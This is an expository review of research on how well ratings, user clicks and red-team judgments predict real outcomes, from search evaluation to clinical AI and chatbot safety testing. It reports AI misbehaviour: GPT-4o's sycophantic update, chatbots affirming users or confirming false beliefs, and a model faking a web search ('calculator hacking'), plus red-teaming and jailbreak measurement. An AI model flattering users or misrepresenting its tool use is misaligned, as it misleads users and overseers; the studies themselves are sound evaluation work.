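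Scores from a separate reward model, trained on expert annotators' judgments of helpfulness, fell by 4% for the first chatbot and 16% for the second. Once training put enough weight on users' hearts, gains in hearts therefore came with lower scores by annotators' standards. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether users got what they came for, so the experiment doesn't show which signal better predicted that.

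Nie and colleagues decided against using similar signals directly as rewards for Meta's characters. They found that people often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up only to the final answer, so a model trained on this feedback learns to answer at length without asking. Reactions also depend on earlier turns in the conversation and on why people are using the character, so a model can predict them without evaluating the latest reply. In a small study, though, predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed well with the annotator-based reward model. Meta used these two predictions only to help select training examples.

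### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, an example of what can happen when training gives too much weight to users' reactions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

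That diagnosis was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. It is plausible, because people tend to click thumbs-up on replies that agree with them, but how much of the problem came from clicks is unknown. OpenAI also didn't disclose what the main reward signal was made of, so the episode can't be counted as evidence in favor of paid raters.

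Offline evaluations and a small live experiment looked good before release, and only some expert testers sensed a problem. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style.

The live experiment may well have measured users' immediate reactions correctly. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A larger test of the same kind would have measured the same reactions more precisely and probably led to the same decision.

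Late on the Sunday after the rollout, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when a live experiment looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before release. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. Letting judgments about behavior overrule favorable results with users makes sense if the aim is to serve users and not only to predict their clicks. It also risks false alarms, since testers will sometimes dislike a harmless change.

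### Feedback that users write

When users ask again, correct a mistake or complain, they often explain what went wrong, which a thumbs-down can't show. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, extracted such feedback from two collections of chatbot conversations and found that training on its content improved models on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

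Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They asked two AI models to improve 1,000 replies that real users had criticized, once with the criticism and once without it. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

| Model revising the reply | Without the user's feedback | With the user's feedback |
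|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 26% | 53% |

An AI judge that compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the feedback, still tended to prefer the one written without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge picked it just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. An evaluation that relies on this kind of judge would make useful feedback seem not to help.

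The figures for real conversations may be unreliable. Another AI judge decided whether a revision had fixed the problem by checking it against the user's feedback, which favors a model that has read the feedback. The judge also agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers had an AI model make four flawed versions of each of 500 good replies, each with a different kind of error, such as a swapped cause and effect. The model also wrote feedback on each of the 2,000 flawed replies. Here the verdicts agreed well with the human check (0.81). Feedback raised the rate of successful repairs from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. The direct judge preferred the correct reply in only 54.6% of the decisive cases for the larger model, but in 80.9% for the smaller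 one.

These results are good evidence that written feedback contains information that models can't supply themselves. They don't yet show that the feedback is a good training signal, because each model was only revising a reply after being given the relevant complaint. Liu and colleagues tested something harder: whether feedback on old conversations could improve answers to new questions.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This was about half of the feedback. Removing it is sensible when training one model for everybody, but a personal requirement may decide whether that user is satisfied. The researchers also didn't test whether human raters miss the same fixes as the AI judge. Raters might, since someone who hasn't seen the complaint also has to find the error alone.

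### Votes on public websites

Votes on question-and-answer sites also record what people respond to outside an annotation setting. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They used votes to sort each question's answers into four levels of engagement, then asked language models to write answers aimed at each level.

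In the reported gap between "AI preference" and real engagement, "AI preference" means the qualities that language models add when asked for a more popular answer, not the preferences of raters. The models mostly added explicit reasoning, with more claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among real answers, such reasoning was weakly associated with fewer votes, while emotional appeal and memorable wording were associated with more. A statistical model that had learned to recognize the intended popularity of AI-written answers was useless for ranking real ones (a correlation of −0.07).

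AI judges were poor at ranking the real answers too. The average correlation between their rankings and the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18 across four models. These low correlations are a reason to be cautious about using AI-generated preference labels to predict engagement on such sites.

In the study, 100 annotators compared real answers with AI answers to the same questions. They chose the AI answer as the one they would like or endorse 60.4% of the time, with a margin of about 8 points, but as the more human-looking one only 6.7% of the time. Nobody posted the AI answers on the sites, where users might also have voted for them, so these results don't show that annotators and users disagree.

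Zhang and colleagues could test the link directly by having annotators rank the real answers to each question and comparing that ranking with the votes. An answer can also attract votes because it was posted early or its author is famous, so the fairest comparison would use answers posted at about the same time by authors with similar followings.

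## Ratings compared with users' results and well-being

Votes, hearts and engagement show how people react to an answer, but a popular answer may not help them. To test whether it does, researchers must measure results separately, such as how much a searcher found or whether a patient recovered. Search-engine researchers have compared ratings with such results for decades.

### Assessors' judgments and searchers' success

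In the standard test of a search engine, assessors mark which documents are relevant to each of a set of topics, and researchers score the engine on how close to the top it ranks those documents. Users take no part in the test. A common score is average precision. If an engine ranks the only two relevant documents first and fourth, precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/4 at rank four, so average precision is the mean of the two, 0.75.

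*Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?* (Hersh, Turpin and colleagues, 2000) tested whether a search method with a better score helps real searchers. The researchers tried several ranking methods on 14 topics from TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations, and picked the one that improved most on a standard baseline. It raised average precision by 81%, from 0.21 to 0.39. They then asked 12 librarians and 12 graduate students to search a newspaper archive on six new topics, such as which countries import Cuban sugar. Searchers had 20 minutes per topic to find as many different answers as they could, using the baseline for three topics and the new method for the other three.

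Searchers found 33% of the known answers with the baseline and 39% with the new method. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226), and all of it came from the Cuban sugar topic.

The new method's advantage by the assessors' judgments was also much smaller on the new topics, so the searchers' results aren't clear evidence that those judgments failed. When Hersh and colleagues scored both methods on those six topics, the new method's average precision was only 17.6% higher than the baseline's, close to the searchers' relative gain of 18.2%. They suggest that the baseline did better on the new topics because these had about three times as many relevant documents. Choosing the best of several methods on only 14 topics probably also exaggerated the new method's earlier advantage.

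Average precision and searchers' results agreed when averaged across topics, but not on individual topics. About 60% of the net gain in average precision came from a topic on declining birth rates, where searchers did no better with the new method. On two other topics, the new method scored worse than the baseline, but searchers did about equally well with both. With only 12 searches per method on each topic, the experiment could have missed real differences.

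A larger study in 2008 gave more support to assessors' judgments. Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, in *The Good and the Bad System*, had 56 students search on 56 TREC topics, using three search engines with the same interface. For each topic, the researchers used assessors' judgments to pick the best and worst engines. Students then had seven minutes to save relevant documents, without knowing which engine they were using. All the differences in the table are statistically significant.

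| Measure | Worse engine | Better engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Relevant documents saved | 2.21 | 3.37 |
| Minutes to first relevant document | 1.83 | 1.47 |
| Queries typed | 4.09 | 3.27 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 4) | 2.04 | 2.34 |

The benefit was smaller when the engines were closer in average precision. On the 14 topics with the smallest relative gap, where the better engine's average precision was about 30% higher, students saved 2.50 relevant documents with the better engine and 2.32 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The methods in Hersh's user experiment were even closer, so its inconclusive result is not surprising.

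The study's design favored finding that the judgments predict users' success in two ways. The researchers picked the best and worst engine separately for each topic, which produced a fourfold gap in average precision, but a company has to choose a single engine for all queries. They also counted a saved document only if TREC's assessors had marked it relevant, so the judgments helped define success. When they counted every document that students saved, the better engine still led by 5.31 to 3.96 over all 56 topics, but the difference was no longer reliable in smaller groups of topics.

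Relevance judgments can fail to predict users' results even when result lists have very different scores. Al-Maskari and colleagues describe an experiment by Turpin and Scholer in which 30 people used lists with average precision between 0.55 and 0.95. Higher-scoring lists did not help them find one relevant document faster, and helped only a little when they had five minutes to find as many as possible. *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation* (Scholer and Turpin, 2009) later reported that judgments of the first result alone did predict users' success on a common web search task. The mismatch may be due to average precision scoring the whole list, including results that someone who needs one good page may never look at.

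Al-Maskari's data fit this explanation. The time students took to find a first relevant document was most closely related to the quality of the top ten results, while the number of documents they saved was most closely related to the quality of the top 200. The same judgments can therefore predict users' success well or badly, depending on whether the score researchers calculate from them matches what users are trying to do.

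Scholer and Turpin also recommended counting marginally relevant documents as irrelevant, after finding that users could barely tell the two apart. AI developers could check whether answers that raters call "slightly helpful" help users.

### Programmers' preferences and their speed

In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to solve coding tasks. Some worked without AI, while others had one of seven now-obsolete models as either a chat assistant or an autocomplete tool. The researchers compared how often programmers used a model's output with how quickly they finished tasks. Programmers without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The last column combines the chat and autocomplete versions.

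| Model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat replies copied from | Time per task compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | 9% | 29% | 10 seconds longer |
| Code Llama 34B | 5% | 27% | 64 seconds shorter |
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 35% | 78 seconds shorter |

Programmers rated the larger Code Llama model less helpful than the smaller one (3.3 out of 10 compared with 4.2) and used its output least, but they seemed to work faster with it. Some complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code, and its chat version took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the others.

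Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences don't track their productivity. The evidence for this is limited because it depends mostly on one model, and GPT-3.5 did best in every column. Only about 25 to 35 people tested each model in each format, and the differences in use between the two Code Llama models could be due to chance. The clearest evidence of a speed difference comes from the chat versions, where programmers finished tasks 23% faster with the larger model than with the smaller one (95% interval: 3% to 39%).

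The study also suggests that whether accepted code is kept is a better signal than acceptance alone, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to look at it and then delete it. Accepted suggestions from the larger Code Llama stayed in the code more often than those from the smaller one, which fits the results on speed. A developer with usage logs could measure how often code is kept as easily as how often it is accepted.

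### Preferences formed on a stand-in task

Evaluators sometimes replace the task that users will do with one that is easier to measure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment that tested this practice for explanations of AI advice. A simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a meal in a photograph was above a given percentage, and was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

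In the stand-in task, 183 people were told the meals' fat content and predicted the AI's verdict from its explanation. In the actual task, people made their own judgments about the meals with the AI's recommendation to help them, and 65 of them saw both types of explanation. The AI that showed similar meals was preferred by 62% in the stand-in task, but 63% in the actual task preferred the one that listed ingredients.

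People doing the actual task preferred ingredient lists to similar meals as explanations. But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar meals. When the AI was right, the two explanations worked about equally well.

Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the reversal. People can't do the stand-in task without studying the explanation, but someone judging a meal can skip a list that takes effort to read and trust the AI. A small follow-up supports this: 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the stand-in task had.

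A paid rater who has to study an explanation is in much the same position as someone doing the stand-in task. Such a rater would have been wrong here about which explanation users preferred, but would have picked the one that helped users catch errors. That correct pick may have been luck, because people doing the stand-in task predicted the AI's verdicts equally well with both explanations.

### Physicians' ratings and patients' recovery

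The fullest recent comparison comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. It shows green when it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. Clinicians must acknowledge red alerts but can overrule them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

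Penda's quality team had rated 100 responses from an earlier version of the tool, giving 85 of them a 4 or 5 out of 5 and finding none unsafe. But clinicians had to request the advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The raters may have been right about the advice, but its effect on patients also depended on whether clinicians followed it.

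Penda redesigned the tool to run automatically and gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated records from 5,666 of those visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians to act on the alerts and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to about 20%. In the following seven weeks, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

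Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (between 0.22 and 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups, so it is unlikely to have produced this one. A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the study). Some of the improvement could therefore be in the notes rather than the care, especially for errors in taking a patient's history, which fell by 32%.

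The effect was larger when AI models did the rating, with 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because AI Consult also uses a language model to check notes, so clinicians could learn to write notes that language models rate highly.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit to ask how they felt. In the group whose clinicians had the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.234). Given the margin of error, the share not feeling better in the group with the tool could be anywhere from 1.3 percentage points lower to 0.3 points higher.

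The study was too small to settle the question. If the tool really cut the share from 4.3% to 3.8%, a study of this size would find a significant difference less than a quarter of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 24,000 answers per group, but the published margins imply only 4,000 to 5,000. (These estimates treat every patient as independent. Patients who share a clinician are not quite independent, so the true requirement is higher.)

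The result therefore doesn't show that physicians' ratings failed to predict recovery. A fall from 4.3% to 3.8% is a reduction of about 12%, close to the 13% reduction in treatment errors, but the data are also consistent with no benefit. About 60% of patients didn't answer the call, and those who did may not be typical. Nearly all of those who answered were feeling better, so better care could improve this measure only slightly.

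Patients' behavior can also be a misleading sign of good care. Of the patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medication, 7.9% went to another pharmacy or clinic on their own, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Korom and colleagues think patients stayed because they felt their need for medicine had been met, whether or not the medicine was justified. The two groups may also have had different illnesses, and the researchers ran this analysis only after seeing the data. But a clinic that counted returning patients as a sign of quality could reward unnecessary prescriptions.

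### When users approve of flattery

Cheng and colleagues had people discuss their own conflicts in live chats with a flattering or critical chatbot. In another experiment, closer to a paid rater's position, they gave 804 people somebody else's dilemma, based on a Reddit post whose writer the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the poster and read an AI reply that either supported the poster or agreed with the forum. Those who read the supportive reply rated its quality 9% higher than those who read the other reply, the same difference as in the live chats, and were 28% less willing to repair the relationship.

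In this case, outsiders' ratings would have predicted users' approval very well, but they would not have helped identify the reply more likely to lead to an apology, because both groups liked the same thing.

The size of the effect depends on what the researchers compared flattery with. In the live chat, they told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic, and the difference might have been smaller with a balanced one. The published version reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, so this kind of flattery was common outside the experiments.

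*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used an AI model to classify 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead users to believe something false, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Examples include Claude confirming that a user's relatives are part of a conspiracy, or writing messages to a partner that the user sends word for word.

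Severe cases were rare. The most common severe type, in which the chatbot could distort a user's view of reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. The classifier's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

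The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. This doesn't prove that users liked the harmful part, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The people who leave ratings may also differ from other users. But if users had noticed these problems and disliked them, the ratings would probably have been lower.

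The ratings also depended on whether users realized that something had gone wrong. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. Some who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot wrote, "it wasn't me." Approval was above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, since users who still held the belief had no reason to rate the chatbot lower.

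Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favor disempowering responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such responses, sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and selected among them with a reward model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Selecting more strongly for high reward scores barely changed the share of disempowering responses. The reward model thus favored them less than users' clicks would suggest, but it didn't select against them either. The prompts were artificial, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

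### Why predicting approval perfectly is not enough

Suppose 80% of users would give a thumbs-up to the reassuring reply about the missed wedding, and 65% to the frank one. Suppose 30% would make peace with the sister after the reassuring reply, and 45% after the frank one. A rater who predicts every thumbs-up correctly will choose the reassuring reply, even though 15 fewer users per hundred would reconcile with the sister after reading it.

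Hiring more raters, paying them better or recruiting the users themselves won't help, because the ratings already match approval perfectly. When the user rates the conversation, the quarrel hasn't been resolved yet, so the rating can't reflect how it turns out. The sister, who may be the worst affected, doesn't rate the conversation. The live experiment before OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback had the same weakness.

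To identify the better reply, researchers therefore need to ask raters a different question. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which raters can check in the text. Ratings based on this check might be worse at predicting approval but better at predicting repair, though Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

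### The objection that this is paternalistic

A developer who trains on such ratings overrules what users say they like, and users may reasonably resent that. They know things about their lives that no rater does. Someone who has finally cut off an abusive relative may need support, and a chatbot that urges them to apologize could do harm. Cheng and colleagues count willingness to repair a relationship as the better outcome, but they chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. They also note that their human comparison answers probably reflect American norms.

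Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high approval rates could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. They also warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgments with its own could disempower the user, even if this is well intended. By that standard, a chatbot that lectures every user about forgiveness could be as much of a problem as one that flatters them.

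But training on approval isn't neutral either, because it gives users' first reactions priority over what they think later. A developer could give more weight to the later view by asking people after a few weeks whether they are glad they took the advice. This still leaves the decision to users. It would identify messages that people regretted sending, but not false beliefs they still held.

Approval can also rest on a misunderstanding. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the flattering AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. If they wanted an honest outside opinion and thought they were getting one, reducing the flattery would give them what they wanted. Researchers could test this by telling people how each chatbot behaves and letting them choose. Some would probably still pick the flattering one, which would weaken the case for overruling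 them.

The objection is weaker when a rater corrects a fact. A physician who gives a low rating to a response recommending an unnecessary antibiotic is using knowledge the patient lacks, even if the patient wanted the drug. A rater's judgment that a user owes their sister an apology is harder to justify, because it depends on the family's history and the user's values.

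## From red-team judgments to failures in real use

Suppose a red-teamer gets a model to write a threatening message with no real target, and a rater marks it as harmful. To predict trouble in deployment from that judgment, a developer also has to know whether the output really was harmful, whether users would create the situation that produced it, and whether anyone would be worse off as a result. Different research addresses each question, and much of it doesn't involve raters.

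### Whether the output was harmful

Anthropic published early data on how much people agree on whether a red-team attempt succeeded. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 American crowd workers try to make AI assistants "behave badly" and collected 38,961 attempts. Workers rated the success of each of their own attempts from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 transcripts on the same scale. Agreement among the four raters, corrected for chance, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the worker's own rating.

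The red-teamers reported success about 35% of the time. Two raters who each call 35% of attempts successful would agree on 54.5% of them by chance, and a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49 means that they still disagree on about 23%. So a developer could get a noticeably different success rate by changing the raters.

The researchers had deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They also asked workers how harmful and how actionable the responses were, but found no clear signal in the answers. They doubted that workers could judge some topics at all. For example, someone without training in chemistry can't tell whether instructions for making a drug would work.

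Google's DICES dataset shows how much safety judgments depend on who makes them. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) analyzed ratings from 104 Americans who each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. For each conversation, raters answered 16 safety questions, and the researchers counted the conversation as unsafe for a rater if any of that rater's answers was yes. A company safety expert also judged each conversation and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. In 30% of all conversations, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe, and in 4% it was the other way around.

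The majority rule probably explains part of this gap, since it hides large minorities who object. The experts also write the company's guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy while the raters gave personal opinions.

Ratings differed among demographic groups in complicated ways. *DICES* found more agreement among Latine raters than within other groups on one measure. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) reports that ethnicity affected safety ratings only in combination with factors such as gender or the severity of the conversation. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. But a statistical model that included such combinations predicted ratings about as well as one that didn't.

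The chatbots in these studies are obsolete, but red-teaming still has no common standard for judging success. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed practitioners and found no rigorous criteria for choosing annotators or designing human evaluations. One practitioner had hired crowd workers to check a classifier's output, while others relied on students or collaborators.

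Software now makes most of these judgments, at least in published research. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 13 used human annotation. Five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers applied eight automated evaluators from this literature to the same 1,040 responses from two older open models, and one researcher labeled the responses by hand.

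All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the responses, or 89%. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher had labeled as successful attacks. The high overall agreement came almost entirely from obviously harmless responses. One evaluator found Llama-3 about twice as vulnerable as Llama-2, another found the reverse (though that difference could be due to chance), and the researcher found almost no difference.

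Some of the disagreements were mistakes, as when one evaluator flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other disagreements arose because "success" can mean that the model did what the request asked or that its output could hurt someone. When Llama-3 was asked for fake news, it wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged it for violence, and two treated it as parody. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. When an AI judge scored responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

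Every evaluator still ranked one method of attack far above the other, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) similarly reports that three automated judges agreed moderately to substantially on single cases (0.47 to 0.66), and that their averages over many cases showed broadly the same trends. Harm ratings therefore seem good enough to show that one model is much worse than another, but not to count how many harmful responses either produces.

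Human labels aren't a firm standard for settling these disputes. Wan and colleagues had only one annotator, who could judge whether code would run but not whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. In the PluriHarms data, some raters scored rewordings of the same request very differently.

### Whether users would create the situation

Suppose every harm rating is correct. The number of failures in deployment still depends on how often users put the model in the situation that the red-teamer tested:

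expected failures = conversations × frequency of the situation × failure rate

The table applies this to 100 million conversations, with invented figures.

| Situation | Frequency | Conversations affected | Failure rate | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants help threatening a relative | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| A user asks whether two common medicines are safe together | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

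A red-team report would present the threats as the serious problem, because the model fails 40 times as often when asked for a threat as when asked the question about medicines. In deployment, the medicines question leads to 25 times as many failures as requests for threats.

The developer also has to consider severity. If a threatening message does 50 times as much harm as a wrong answer about medicines, the 40 threats count for as much as 2,000 wrong answers and become the bigger problem again. At any ratio below 25, the wrong answers matter more. People have to judge that ratio because usage logs don't contain it.

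Red-teaming distorts the frequencies because the testers choose the situations. Almost every red-team conversation involves somebody trying to make the model misbehave, which may be true of very few conversations in deployment. The question about medicines may never come up, because the testers aren't ill and have no reason to ask it sincerely. Ordinary conversations can also go wrong without hostility, as when Claude confirmed some users' false beliefs.

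Even the hostile attempts aren't a fair sample of what hostile users would do. Of Anthropic's 324 red-teamers, about 50 made 80% of the attempts, and some reused a template with small changes, which let them finish more tasks for the same pay per task. Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get malicious code, although the models had learned some programming. Coworkers who tested the models informally found kinds of failure that the crowd workers had missed.

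Algorithms that search for failures have the same weakness. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimized search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss others by searching in the wrong place.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how often real users are hostile. It collected 10,166 opening messages from a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in the spring of 2023, and classed 7.1% as toxic. In 1.75% of the messages, users were trying to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules, which is known as jailbreaking. These figures estimate how often users send such messages, not how often the chatbot fails when they do. They probably overstate hostility in ordinary use, since many people who try a new research demonstration want to see what it will do.

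*ToxicChat* also shows how poorly harm labels from one setting can carry over to another. The researchers trained a classifier on six existing datasets, drawn largely from social media and machine-written text, and tested it on messages from chatbot users. It recognized 37% of the toxic messages and only 5% of the jailbreak attempts. When trained on labeled messages from the chatbot instead, the same classifier recognized 69% of the toxic messages and 84% of the jailbreak attempts. Toxic messages differ between the two settings because people on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions.

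### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Small tests usually miss rare failures, so Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast these failures from prompts that have not yet produced any. For each prompt, they estimate p, the probability that it will lead to the unwanted output, either by sampling many responses or from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. If a model refuses a request in all but one of 1,000 tries, p is about 0.001.

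The forecast uses only the ten prompts with the highest p, because most of the risk comes from the riskiest prompts. Jones and colleagues found that −ln(p) for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a p of 0.1%, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 1%. Then −ln(p) has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, to 3.1 and then 2.0, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should have a p of about 4.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no failures could therefore learn that somebody in a large deployment will probably find a prompt that causes failures fairly often.

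Small probabilities also add up across prompts:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, although no single prompt looks risky.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A developer can still use such coarse forecasts to judge whether to expect a problem that the test didn't reveal.

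The researchers simulated these deployments, drawing both the small test and the large deployment from the same collection of prompts written by an AI model. The results are good evidence that the method can extrapolate from few prompts to many, but they don't show whether it works when users' requests differ from the test prompts. The researchers left that question for later work.

### Tests built from real conversations

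OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after release. Its standard safety tests use difficult prompts taken from real conversations, many of them chosen because earlier models had responded badly. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, the company warns against treating the results as failure rates in ordinary use. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic." The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning, and does so separately for tests of how the model treats users under 18.

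In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried a more representative test at OpenAI. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. An AI grader checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the share of flagged responses as their forecast, and after release they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

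They did this for several models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the main forecasts before looking at the actual rates, although they had updated the procedure after the model's release. The table compares the simulation with forecasts based on the difficult prompts and with the assumption that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

| Comparison | Simulated conversations | Alternative |
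|---|---|---|
| Predicted the direction of change in disallowed content, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | Difficult prompts: 7 of 13 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of disallowed content | 6 of 9 | Difficult prompts: 3 of 9 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate, all kinds of misbehavior | 11 of 20 | No change: 9 of 20 |
| Closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate, where it changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 | No change: 3 of 11 |

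This is the most direct evidence available that ordinary conversations predict changes in failure rates better than deliberately difficult ones. The difficult prompts did little better than chance at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. But the simulation did not beat the assumption of no change overall, because many rates barely changed between models, and it was most useful when rates did change.

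Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehavior are many times more common than others, so assuming no change would probably also produce a high correlation.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They traced most of their largest errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, changes in what users asked would have thrown the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. This result is encouraging, but it comes from successive versions of one product, and a major new feature could change users' requests much more.

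The same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the actual rates, so its consistent errors affect both. The study therefore shows that OpenAI can often predict what its grader will flag, which may differ from what would harm users. This difference matters more when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a red-team test with 300 harmful responses out of 1,000, it would flag 270 correctly and 7 wrongly. In a million ordinary responses of which 100 are harmful, it would flag 90 correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, making the failure rate look about 100 times too high.

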